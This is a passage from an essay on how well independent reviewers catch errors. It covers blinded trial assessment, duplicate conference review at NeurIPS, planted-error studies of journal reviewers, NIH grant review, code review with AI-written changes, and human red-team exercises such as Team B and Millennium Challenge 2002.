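| Same outcomes scored twice within a trial | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | Moderate |
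| Wider pool of 12 studies | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | Low |
| Adjusted for other differences between trials | 397 | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | Very low |

The within-trial figure of 0.86 is much closer to 1 than the 0.64 of the 2012 review. The pool was also larger, and included a comparison of local investigators with blinded central reviewers in early cancer trials. Taken at face value, 0.86 would turn a blinded odds ratio of 0.80 into an unblinded one of 0.69, compared with 0.51 using the 2012 figure.

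Pitre and colleagues treat 10% as the smallest difference that matters in practice. They rated the within-trial result moderate instead of high because its interval extends to 0.92, just short of that threshold. The adjusted result comes from a single study, and its interval allows an important bias in either direction. Pitre and colleagues conclude that trials without blinded assessors probably overstate benefits by a modest amount. That is a fair reading of the evidence, and a modest bias can still matter because most treatments have modest effects.

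### Blinding in practice

Even when patients and doctors have to know the treatment, as in most surgical trials, someone else can often score the outcome without knowing it. To see how often researchers arrange this, Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, reviewed trials published in four leading medical journals in 2010. Of the 125 that were at least partly open and had an outcome that someone needed to assess, only 26% reported blinded assessment, 22% had unblinded assessment, and 51% didn't report which they used. Reporting may have improved since then.

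Outcomes that someone had to rate were no more likely to be assessed blind than instrument readings (24% against 30%). Blinding varied more with who did the scoring, as assessment was blinded in 71% of the trials that used an independent assessor with no other role in the patients' care, but in 24% of those that relied on a carer or physician. Using an independent assessor does not itself hide the treatment, but it makes hiding it much easier.

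Patients usually score their own pain and other symptoms, but they are hard to blind and have good reason to hope that the treatment works. Moustgaard's team cite a review of 12 trials, mainly of complementary medicine, that randomly assigned patients to a blinded or an unblinded version of the same comparison. Treatment effects based on patients' reports were 0.56 standard deviations larger without blinding. Biased scoring may not explain all of this difference, because hope can also change how patients feel.

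Blinding can also fail without anyone noticing. In the stroke trial IMS III, patients received a clot-dissolving drug either alone or with a procedure to treat the blocked artery. Three months later, assessors who had not been told the treatment scored each patient's disability and then guessed which treatment the patient had received. In *Blinding of outcome assessors and its association with outcome*, van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) found that 58.2% of 459 guesses were right, more than the 50% they expected by chance. Assessors were very sure of 28 guesses, and 24 of those were right.

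Correct guesses were associated with better scores among patients who had the procedure and worse scores among those who hadn't. Assessors could have produced this pattern by learning the treatment and letting it bias their scores. They could also have produced it while scoring fairly, if they didn't know the treatment and guessed "procedure" whenever a patient had recovered well. Assessors mostly said that they had guessed from the patient's improvement, and nobody reported that a patient had revealed the treatment.

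Van der Ende and colleagues recommend asking assessors to guess which treatment the patient received, both before and after they examine the patient. An assessor who can name the treatment before the examination must have learned it from some other source.

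## What outside reviewers of papers and grants catch and miss

Reviewers of papers and grants must judge how good or promising a piece of work is, which is a broader question than those blinded assessors answer in a clinical trial, such as whether a wound has healed. Usually no later test shows whether the reviewers were right, but researchers can check whether reviewers agree by sending the same work to two separate groups.

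### The same papers before two committees

NeurIPS, the conference whose authors gave their papers a median 70% chance of acceptance, has twice had two committees review the same papers independently. In 2014 its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, split the reviewers into two committees and had both judge about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. They re-examined the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

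Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger repeat of the experiment in 2021. They duplicated a random tenth of the papers, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for them, and split these reviewers at random between the two copies. The reviewers didn't know that another copy existed, but the papers' authors did because they had to answer two sets of reviews.

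| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In both years, a different set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The committees did better than chance, but not by much.

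Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the chairs who had handled the disputed papers in 2021. In 48% of the answers, the chairs said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. Sometimes one committee had found a faulty proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. The conference judged that four papers accepted by one committee had a fatal flaw, and rejected them.

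The 23% disagreement rate includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, all counted as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers. Some authors also put more work into answering the friendlier set of reviews, which could have made the committees disagree more often. For 50 papers, they answered only that set, but the conference accepted just two of those papers, so ignoring one set entirely explains few of the 203 disagreements.

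### What a single decision is worth

It is tempting to conclude that half of the accepted papers didn't deserve their place, but this doesn't follow, because the second committee makes mistakes too. Suppose that 22.7% of the 2021 papers deserved acceptance, which is also the average share that the committees accepted, and that the committees made their mistakes independently. Let each committee accept a deserving paper with probability *a* and an undeserving one with probability *b*. The committees both accepted 99 of the 882 papers, or 11.2%, so

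0.227*a* + 0.773*b* = 0.227

0.227*a*² + 0.773*b*² = 0.112

The solution is *a* ≈ 0.68 and *b* ≈ 0.09. On these assumptions, about two-thirds of the accepted papers deserved acceptance, even though a second committee would have accepted only half of them. If the committees shared some mistakes, for example because both favoured fashionable topics, they were less accurate than this estimate suggests.

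A single decision is therefore moderate evidence about a paper. In 2021, the second committee accepted 49% of the papers that the first had accepted and 15% of those it had rejected. Selection for a talk or other special attention was weaker evidence. One committee picked 29 papers and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only three, compared with about one expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that a more selective conference would probably be more arbitrary.

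Cortes and Lawrence also found that, among 414 accepted papers from 2014, review scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. However, accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and this narrow range makes any correlation harder to see. Grant reviewers may have the same difficulty. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports on a simulation of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that had a similar result.

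The two experiments gave similar results although submissions had grown more than fivefold, which counts against the view of many researchers that the field's growth causes the inconsistency. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, extends the comparison to ICLR, another large machine learning conference. ICLR has never reviewed papers twice in this way, so Huang used public scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how much reviewers of the same paper differ, then simulated two committees. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years.

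The method probably understates disagreement. When Huang tested it against the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, it estimated 21.9%, well below the actual 26.6%. One likely reason is that reviewers discuss a paper before they settle their scores. The method attributes any agreement from that discussion to the paper's quality, but a different group might have agreed on a different view.

### Papers with errors planted in them

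Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that choose papers by counting the references. Such committees would agree perfectly. To measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, researchers need papers with known mistakes.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) planted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

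Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. This fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments can invalidate the comparison. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. The counts may understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list a third.

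Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, which helps. If each reviewer independently finds 29% of the major errors, three reviewers will together find about 64% (1 − 0.71³), or between five and six of the nine. In practice they will probably find fewer, because reviewers tend to catch the same conspicuous errors and miss the same subtle ones.

Reviewers also differed more than chance would explain. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the weaknesses of peer review, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally good, it would have been at most about 1.4. An author's chance of having a mistake caught therefore depends a good deal on who reviews the paper.

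Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught training package or no training. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit organisation for the life sciences, the trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than the others soon afterwards, but the advantage was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made them more likely to recommend rejection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers in total, and found no effect on the quality of their reports. Results varied between the trials and the interval around the pooled estimate was wide, so a modest benefit is still possible.

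### Close experts and novel proposals

An editor who wants to catch more errors could choose reviewers who know the subject more closely. Berg's circus study is consistent with this, since other creators were the best at forecasting how an act would do. But close experts may also apply a different standard, which is hard to detect in ordinary peer review because editors choose experts to fit the work.

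Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided this problem by assigning reviewers at random. A US medical school had called for short proposals on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the school, only some of whom worked on endocrine disease, and gave each of them 15 random proposals to score from 1 to 10. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. The researchers measured how close each proposal was to a reviewer's own work by comparing its subject keywords with those of the reviewer's papers.

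Reviewers whose expertise was closer to a proposal gave it lower scores. The closest reviewers scored about 0.9 points below the most distant ones, after adjusting for each reviewer's general harshness and each proposal's quality. This is a large difference, because the scores have a standard deviation of only 1.7 after the same adjustments. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the closeness itself must have lowered the scores.

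Boudreau and colleagues think experts give lower scores to proposals close to their own work because they see more of the flaws, while the merits are plain to everybody. The researchers found no sign that experts were marking down rivals instead. Scores fell steadily with closeness, with no sharp drop for the nearest competitors, and the penalty was no larger for proposals that were both close and novel, which a rival would have most reason to fear. This makes self-interest less likely, but it doesn't prove that the experts were right, because nobody knows how good the proposals were.

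The choice of reviewers also affected the order of the proposals. Ranking them by the scores of their closest experts, instead of by all their reviewers, moved the average proposal by 32 places out of 150. Two random orders would differ by about 50 places on average. Part of the change must be noise, since the average score from a few experts varies more than the average from about 14 reviewers.

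Novel proposals also scored lower. The researchers called a proposal novel if it combined keywords that had rarely or never appeared together in the medical literature. Among proposals from the school's own staff, the most novel scored about 2.7 points below the least novel, after adjusting for the author's record and several features of the proposal. Most of this drop came from the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

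The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on closeness, because nobody can assign novelty at random. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that very novel proposals may really be worse on average. But if reviewers do undervalue novelty, as Berg suspected circus managers of doing, adding more reviewers won't correct the bias, because averaging scores removes only the errors that reviewers don't share. Hiding authors' names won't correct it either, because these reviewers already didn't know who wrote the proposals.

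### Knowledge and favouritism at the NIH

Grant committees usually know whose work they are judging. At the NIH, the largest funder of biomedical research, scientists score other scientists' applications, including some from their own narrow field. The economist Danielle Li asked whether such reviewers favour their field, know more about it, or both.

Her method distinguishes bias from knowledge by their effects on funding rates. Bias raises the rate for both strong and weak applications in the expert's field, while knowledge widens the gap between them. Suppose that a committee without close experts funds 30% of strong applications and 10% of weak ones. Adding a close expert who is only biased might raise both figures by five points, to 35% and 15%. Adding one who is only better informed might raise the first to 35% and lower the second to 5%.

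In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, a working paper on nearly 100,000 grant applications, Li (2013) needed to know how good the applications were, including those that the NIH turned down. Scientists often apply for these large grants with the research almost done and publish it whatever the outcome. Li therefore matched the titles of applications to papers that the same scientists published soon afterwards, and counted those papers' citations.

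Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with quality. But NIH committees have both permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary ones, who have similar scientific records but less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. The comparison is fair if, among applicants cited by the same number of reviewers, better applicants are not more likely to have been cited by permanent members.

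Each additional permanent committee member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. Reviewers were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones in their own area. Li estimated that treating close applicants as strangers, which would remove both the favouritism and the reviewers' knowledge, would lower the quality of NIH-funded research by 2 to 3%.

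The published version, Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3%. The advantage of including them is therefore small, and it depends on using citations to measure quality. Li worries that a clubby field may also put off newcomers who would have done good work, a loss that citations cannot measure.

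Reviewers whose own work was close to a proposal scored it more harshly in the medical school's experiment and more generously at the NIH. This may be because reviewers in the experiment scored anonymous proposals alone, while NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and debated the proposals in a meeting. If knowing who applied causes the favouritism, hiding the names could remove some of the bias while still drawing on the reviewers' expertise. That is a guess, because the two studies also measured closeness differently, and experts in a small field can often tell who wrote an anonymous proposal.

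### Reviewing a study before it has results

Reviewers can also judge a study without knowing how it turned out. In a *registered report*, the authors submit the question and the planned method before collecting any data. Reviewers assess the plan, and the journal decides then whether to publish. If it accepts the plan, it publishes the paper whatever the result, as long as the authors follow the plan.

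Reviewers who assess a study's plan before it is run can't excuse a weak method because the result is exciting, or reject a sound study because the result is dull. Early review also removes much of the researchers' incentive to search the data for a positive result. And it lets them correct a fault such as biased randomisation, which reviewers of a finished trial can only report.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary papers and 44% of registered reports.

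Chance cannot explain a gap of 52 percentage points, even with samples this small. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce both the share of negative results that authors and journals leave unpublished and the share that flexible analysis turns into false positives. Unpublished results could explain the gap alone only if the selection were extreme. If 44 of every 100 ordinary studies had positive results and all 44 were published, only about two of the 56 negative studies could be published for the positive share to reach 96%.

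The hypotheses may also have differed. Authors chose the format themselves, and the guarantee of publication matters most to those who expect a negative result, such as someone who doubts a famous finding and wants to repeat the experiment. Registered reports might then have fewer positive results because their hypotheses were less likely to be true, even if early review had no effect. The comparison shows that the two kinds of paper differ greatly, but not how much of the difference the early review caused. In a doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O’Mahony (2023) set out to make a fairer comparison by matching papers by topic and type.

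### When authors and reviewers use the same language model

All these results assume that the reviewers' opinions are their own, but some reviewers now get help from a language model. Huang cites Liang and colleagues (2024), who estimated that a model had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, including 10.6% at ICLR 2024. These are shares of text, not of reviewers, and they don't show whether reviewers let the model form their opinion or only polish their English. Models have improved a lot since then, so the shares could be very different today. Huang had planned to apply the same method to ICLR but could not afford to generate the reference text it requires.

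Reviewers who rely on the same model may agree more while judging less well. Suppose that the quality of papers has a variance of 1 and that each reviewer's error also has a variance of 1, close to the even split between shared and personal opinion that Cortes and Lawrence found in the 2014 scores. Averaging three reviewers with independent errors cuts the error variance to 1/3. The average scores of two such committees then have a correlation of 0.75 with each other and 0.87 with true quality. (Real committees are noisier, as their scores had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021.)

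If all the reviewers on both committees consulted one model, and half of each reviewer's error variance came from it, averaging would not reduce that half. Each committee's error variance would be 1/2 + 1/6, or 2/3. The correlation between the committees would rise to 0.90, while the correlation with true quality would fall to 0.77. An organiser who repeated the NeurIPS experiment would see much more agreement between the committees, even though their decisions had become worse.

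A good model would also make each reviewer more accurate, which could outweigh the loss. In the example, the model would have to halve each reviewer's error variance for the committee to do as well as before.

Authors can use the same model and revise a paper until it produces no more objections. Some revisions will improve the paper, and others will only fit the model's biases. A reviewer who then consults the model is no longer fully independent of the author, even if they have never met and have no common interest. In the earlier example of the hundred ideas, a reviewer who shared half of the proposer's error would overrate the winner by about 0.9 on average.

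The model may be more useful for finding mistakes than for scoring. If a reviewer and a model each independently found 29% of the major errors in a paper, together they would find about half. But if the author has already used the same model to correct the paper, most of the errors it can detect are gone, and the reviewer gains little by running it again.

Planted errors test such help better than a second committee does. An organiser could give reviewers the same flawed papers, randomly assign them to work with or without the model, and count the errors each group finds. Agreement between the reviewers would not affect the count, because the organiser already knows the errors.

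## Code review between programmers

Unlike a grant proposal, a program usually gets tested later, when people run it and report what breaks. This makes software a good place to see what a second reader adds, although the evidence is not clear-cut.

### Why programmers miss their own faults

A programmer who writes a function to average a list of prices will probably test it on three or four prices. If it never occurred to her that the list could be empty, she will neither write code for that case nor test it.

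A programmer who misunderstands a specification can also put the same mistake into both the program and its tests. Suppose a shop's specification offers free delivery on orders over £50, and the programmer reads this as £50 or more. She tests an order of exactly £50, expecting free delivery, and the test passes. This can happen even if she has no pride or career interest in the result. The Register's *Rules of Thumb (sometimes) considered harmful* (2005) gives this kind of error as a good reason for programmers not to test their own work.

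Glenford Myers wrote in his textbook *The Art of Software Testing* (1979) that "A programmer should avoid attempting to test his or her own program", as quoted in lecture slides from the University of Auckland (2015). Purdue University's notes on the book, also titled *The Art of Software Testing*, soften the rule with "whenever possible" and give two reasons. Programmers know what their code is supposed to do, so they may not notice when it does something else, and they don't really want to find errors in it.

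Myers also wanted testers to write down the correct output before running the program. Otherwise they are likely to accept a wrong answer that looks plausible, according to *Software Testing Principles*, O'Reilly's extract from the book's second edition. This precaution helps even when programmers test their own code, but it would not have caught the delivery error because the programmer would have written down the wrong answer.

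Myers compared programmers who test their own code to writers who proofread their own work. The Auckland slides object that good writers revise several times before they show anyone a draft. The Register adds that if programmers do no testing, the specialist testers will spend their time on silly errors and may not reach the complicated ones. So it makes sense for programmers to test their own code first, as long as someone else checks it afterwards.

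### Fagan inspections

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal method, which Fagan developed at IBM, in which a group reads a program before anyone runs it. A typical team has four members: the designer who planned the program, the coder who wrote it, a tester, and a moderator who leads the team. The moderator is a competent programmer, usually from an unrelated project. If the designer also wrote the code, a programmer who works on something similar takes the coder's role.

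An inspection has five steps:

1. *Overview.* The team learns what the program should do and how it is meant to work.
2. *Preparation.* Each member studies the documents alone, along with a ranked list of the kinds of error that recent inspections found.
3. *Inspection.* One member, usually the coder, explains the material in his own words, covering every piece of logic and every branch. The others ask questions, and the moderator records each error with its type and severity. The team does not try to work out solutions.
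4. *Rework.* The designer or coder fixes the errors.
5. *Follow-up.* The moderator makes sure that every problem has been resolved. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan told managers never to use inspection results to appraise programmers. This rule protects the inspection as well as the programmer, because a programmer who expects a penalty for each error has a reason to dispute the findings, and friendly colleagues have a reason not to report errors.

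In a trial on part of an operating system, inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in later testing than code that had been through a *walk-through*. In a walk-through, a group also reads the program, but the author runs the meeting. Since other people read the code in both cases, that alone cannot explain the difference. Some of it may come from taking control of the meeting away from the author, but inspections also had trained moderators, checklists and follow-up, and the trial cannot separate these effects.

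Fagan's other main example is a program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote at the insurer Aetna in 1975. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, and later testing found another eight per thousand. Neither the acceptance test nor the first six months of use revealed any more, so inspections found 82% of the known errors. About half of the errors found by inspection were in the program's logic, and most of these were omissions, like the forgotten empty list.

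The 82% is an upper limit, because it leaves out any errors still undiscovered after six months. Fagan was also reporting on his own method, and he cautioned that IBM's results might not be representative. Still, the figure is far higher than the roughly 29% of planted errors that each *BMJ* reviewer found. A team of four with a checklist and a specification has a much easier task than one reviewer with a manuscript.

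Inspections take a lot of time. Fagan estimated that a team of four would spend 90 to 100 person-hours inspecting systems software, and his listed rates imply that this covers roughly a thousand lines.

### One colleague and 24 lines

Most organisations now use a lighter practice called *modern code review*. A programmer submits a small change through an online tool, and a colleague reads it when convenient, then comments on it or approves it. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examines this practice at Google, using 12 interviews, a survey and the records of about 9 million reviewed changes.

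At Google, a programmer first looks over their change along with the results of automatic checks, then sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer comments on particular lines, and the programmer revises the code or replies. Once satisfied, the reviewer marks the change "Looks Good To Me", and the programmer can add it to the shared code. The median change modifies 24 lines, has one reviewer and completes the process in under four hours. Most changes receive no comments apart from the approval.

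An early employee told Sadowski and colleagues that Google introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, and that finding bugs was a welcome extra. All 44 developers who answered the survey considered code review at Google valuable, but only two said that the comments on their latest change had pointed out a bug.

Two in 44 is about 5%. Google's developers made about 20,000 changes each working day, so at that rate reviewers would catch about 900 bugs a day. The survey is too small to give a precise rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 15%. But the survey does show that reviews can be worthwhile on average even though most find no bugs.

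Studies elsewhere also suggest that reviewers mostly find other kinds of problem. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified the defects found in nine industrial and 23 student code reviews. About three-quarters had no effect on what the software visibly did, but made the code harder to understand or modify. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that developers at Microsoft reviewed code mainly to find defects, but their reviews were less about defects than expected and more about things like sharing knowledge. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) cites the Microsoft developers' complaint that reviews often dwelt on minor logic errors instead of deeper design problems.

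### Review and defects after release

McIntosh and colleagues studied whether better-reviewed code has fewer defects after release, using four releases from three large open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They tested whether this number was linked to the share of changes that had been reviewed, after adjusting for other predictors of defects such as the component's size, its earlier defects and how many occasional contributors had worked on it.

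Components with more of their changes reviewed tended to have fewer defects, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. Before adjustment, 18% of fully reviewed components in Qt 5.0.0 had a defect after release, compared with 23% of the others. In Qt 5.1.0, the gap was wider, at 11% and 35%. Yet after adjustment, the link was significant in 5.0.0 and not in 5.1.0, so the result depends heavily on what the analysis adjusts for.

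Reviewer participation predicted defects more consistently. Among fully reviewed components, those with more changes approved without discussion had more defects in all three releases that the team could test. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted five additional defects in components where at least 84% of the changes were approved only by their own authors. That is an extreme case, and the method rounds fractions of a defect up. A 2015 follow-up by McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, also found a significant link between software quality and reviewers' expertise.

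None of this shows that poor review caused the defects. Some Qt components that existed only to keep old programs working had almost no discussion of their changes, perhaps because the team had turned to newer features. A neglected component may get both careless reviews and careless programming, and would then have more defects even if the reviews made no difference. The data can also understate the benefit of discussion if reviewers argue longest over the riskiest code and that code still fails more often than the rest.

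To measure the effect of review itself, researchers would have to randomly assign code changes to careful or cursory review and count the later defects. Fagan's trial came closer to this than the open-source study did, but it compared two kinds of group review.

### Independent verification and validation

A reviewer on the author's team is a different person from the author but often has the same manager and deadline. Independent verification and validation, which NASA uses for its most critical software, removes more of these ties. *Verification* checks that the software meets its specification, and *validation* checks that software built to that specification would do what its users need. Validation can therefore catch a mistake in the specification, which a reviewer who only compares the code with it would miss.

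NASA set up its programme in 1993, following recommendations made after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The team meets the IEEE's three criteria. It forms its own understanding of the problem instead of adopting the developers'. It decides what to examine and can report findings without the project's permission. The developers don't control its budget, so a project that is running late cannot save money by cutting the checks.

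Such a team costs much more than a colleague's approval, and its benefit is hard to measure because nobody flies the same mission with and without it. A separately managed team may also make the same errors as the developers, since even programs that different teams write independently can fail on the same inputs.

### When models write the code

Ordinary review relies on colleagues having time to read each other's changes. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to review at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output meant the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the shared code.

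The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Not all of the increase is due to the tools, however. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI, allowing for company-wide trends, and their main estimate is that adoption multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46.

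The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company kept up mainly by letting models review code and sending fewer changes to people. Human review declined across the whole company, but reviewers did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

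Despite this decline, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, did not rise. The steady revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have had to undo more changes if the company had started merging many that quickly and obviously broke the product.

The merge rate is much weaker evidence because it measures what reviewers decide, not whether they are right. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it produces a merge rate of 100%.

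Even the revert rate has several possible explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the company may have skipped human review mostly for safe changes. Human reviewers may also have rarely caught this kind of fault, which would fit the Google survey. There may also be more faults that nobody has noticed yet, especially now that fewer people read the code.

Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew faster with AI use than pull requests overall (2.6 times against 1.8), but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. After adjusting for how often developers normally fix bugs and add features, they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, although the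 data don't show which change caused each fault.

A steady revert rate also hides growth in the total number of reverts. If a company triples its number of changes and still reverts 2% of them, its users will encounter three times as many faults serious enough to revert.

Neither rate would reflect most of the problems that reviewers caught in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study. Developers seldom revert a change because it is hard to understand. They discover the problem months later, when someone takes two days to make a modification that should have taken an afternoon.

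## Red teams, appointed dissenters and auditors

A code reviewer is free to find nothing wrong, and often does. Some organisations want more resistance, so they give a person or group the job of finding fault. A *red team* looks for what is wrong with a plan, system or conclusion. A *devil's advocate* argues against a proposal regardless of their own view of it, and an *auditor* checks what a firm reports about itself. But the person or organisation whose work is being checked often chooses these critics, sets their rules, pays them and decides what their findings mean.

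### Team B

In the 1970s, US intelligence agencies wrote a yearly estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed that these estimates understated the progress of Soviet weapons. In 1975 the board proposed that outsiders study the same secret data to see whether it supported different conclusions. The Director of Central Intelligence, William Colby, put the idea off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

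*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, drew on documents and interviews with people from both sides. Team B, usually described as one group, was actually three, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. The committee thought the two technical panels had contributed constructively, with real give-and-take between outsiders and agency analysts.

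The committee was much more critical of the panel on objectives. Members of the advisory board had helped choose the outsiders, and the committee concluded that the panel's membership had "predetermined" the outcome. The panel also spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, although its task was to write alternatives to parts of the new one. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents.

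Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes Paul Warnke, an arms control official, who wrote that the panel's members had all "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". Senator Gary Hart, in separate views attached to the committee's report, called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Both men opposed Team B, but the committee's more restrained verdict supports their point about the panel's membership.

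The advisory board was in effect a proposer. It thought the agencies were underrating the Soviet threat, and it helped pick the people who would evaluate that idea, so the outsiders were independent of the agencies but not of the board. If a panel would have reached the same verdict whatever the files contained, its verdict is no evidence about the Soviet Union. Its criticisms can still be right, and a reader can check each of them against the data.

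The panel prominently claimed that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) compared such claims with Soviet archival documents and concluded that Soviet missiles were not accurate enough to do this. He argues that even a theoretical ability would probably have brought no political gain, because the outcome of an attack was so uncertain. Like Team B, US intelligence estimates had overstated the missiles' accuracy.

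Later accounts often exaggerate what Team B achieved. A newspaper reported in December 1976 that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees", which the committee found to be incorrect. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, by exposing habits such as *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that an adversary thinks the way you do. That may be true of the CIA's methods even though Team B was wrong about Soviet missiles. The committee did not try to settle who was right about the Soviet Union. It recommended that outsiders keep criticising the estimates, but in panels with a broad range of views and under closer supervision.

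### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the war game Millennium Challenge 2002, the sponsor chose a critic who disagreed with it, then took control of his forces after he did well. US Joint Forces Command ran the game over three weeks that summer to assess new ideas for defeating a regional power quickly. The game cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 service members.

*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) is the most complete account and draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, personally picked Paul Van Riper to lead the opposing force. Van Riper was a retired Marine general and a well-known sceptic of the ideas being tested. Kernan promised "free play" and said the opposing force could win.

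Van Riper attacked first, and by Zenko's account he sank 19 American ships within about ten minutes. Real troops were waiting to carry out a landing as part of the exercise and were available for only 36 hours, so Kernan told the controllers to refloat the virtual ships. The controllers later forbade the opposing force to fire on certain aircraft and told it to leave its air defences where the American side could destroy them. When Van Riper found that his chief of staff was taking orders from the controllers, he stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser.

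Most popular versions of the story come from Van Riper, and Zenko calls them misleading for that reason. Van Riper set out his complaints in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), written within days of the exercise. The Pentagon partially declassified the document only in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive (2024). It is detailed first-hand evidence, but Van Riper was angry and had doubted the ideas from the start.

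The U.S. Joint Forces Command had the most reason to deny his main charge, but it admitted in its final report, as quoted by Zenko, that controllers constrained the opposing force "to the point where the end state was scripted". Yet the *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* opens by describing the exercise as the most extensive and realistic assessment of the command's concepts to date. Officials had already told reporters that the exercise had validated every major concept.

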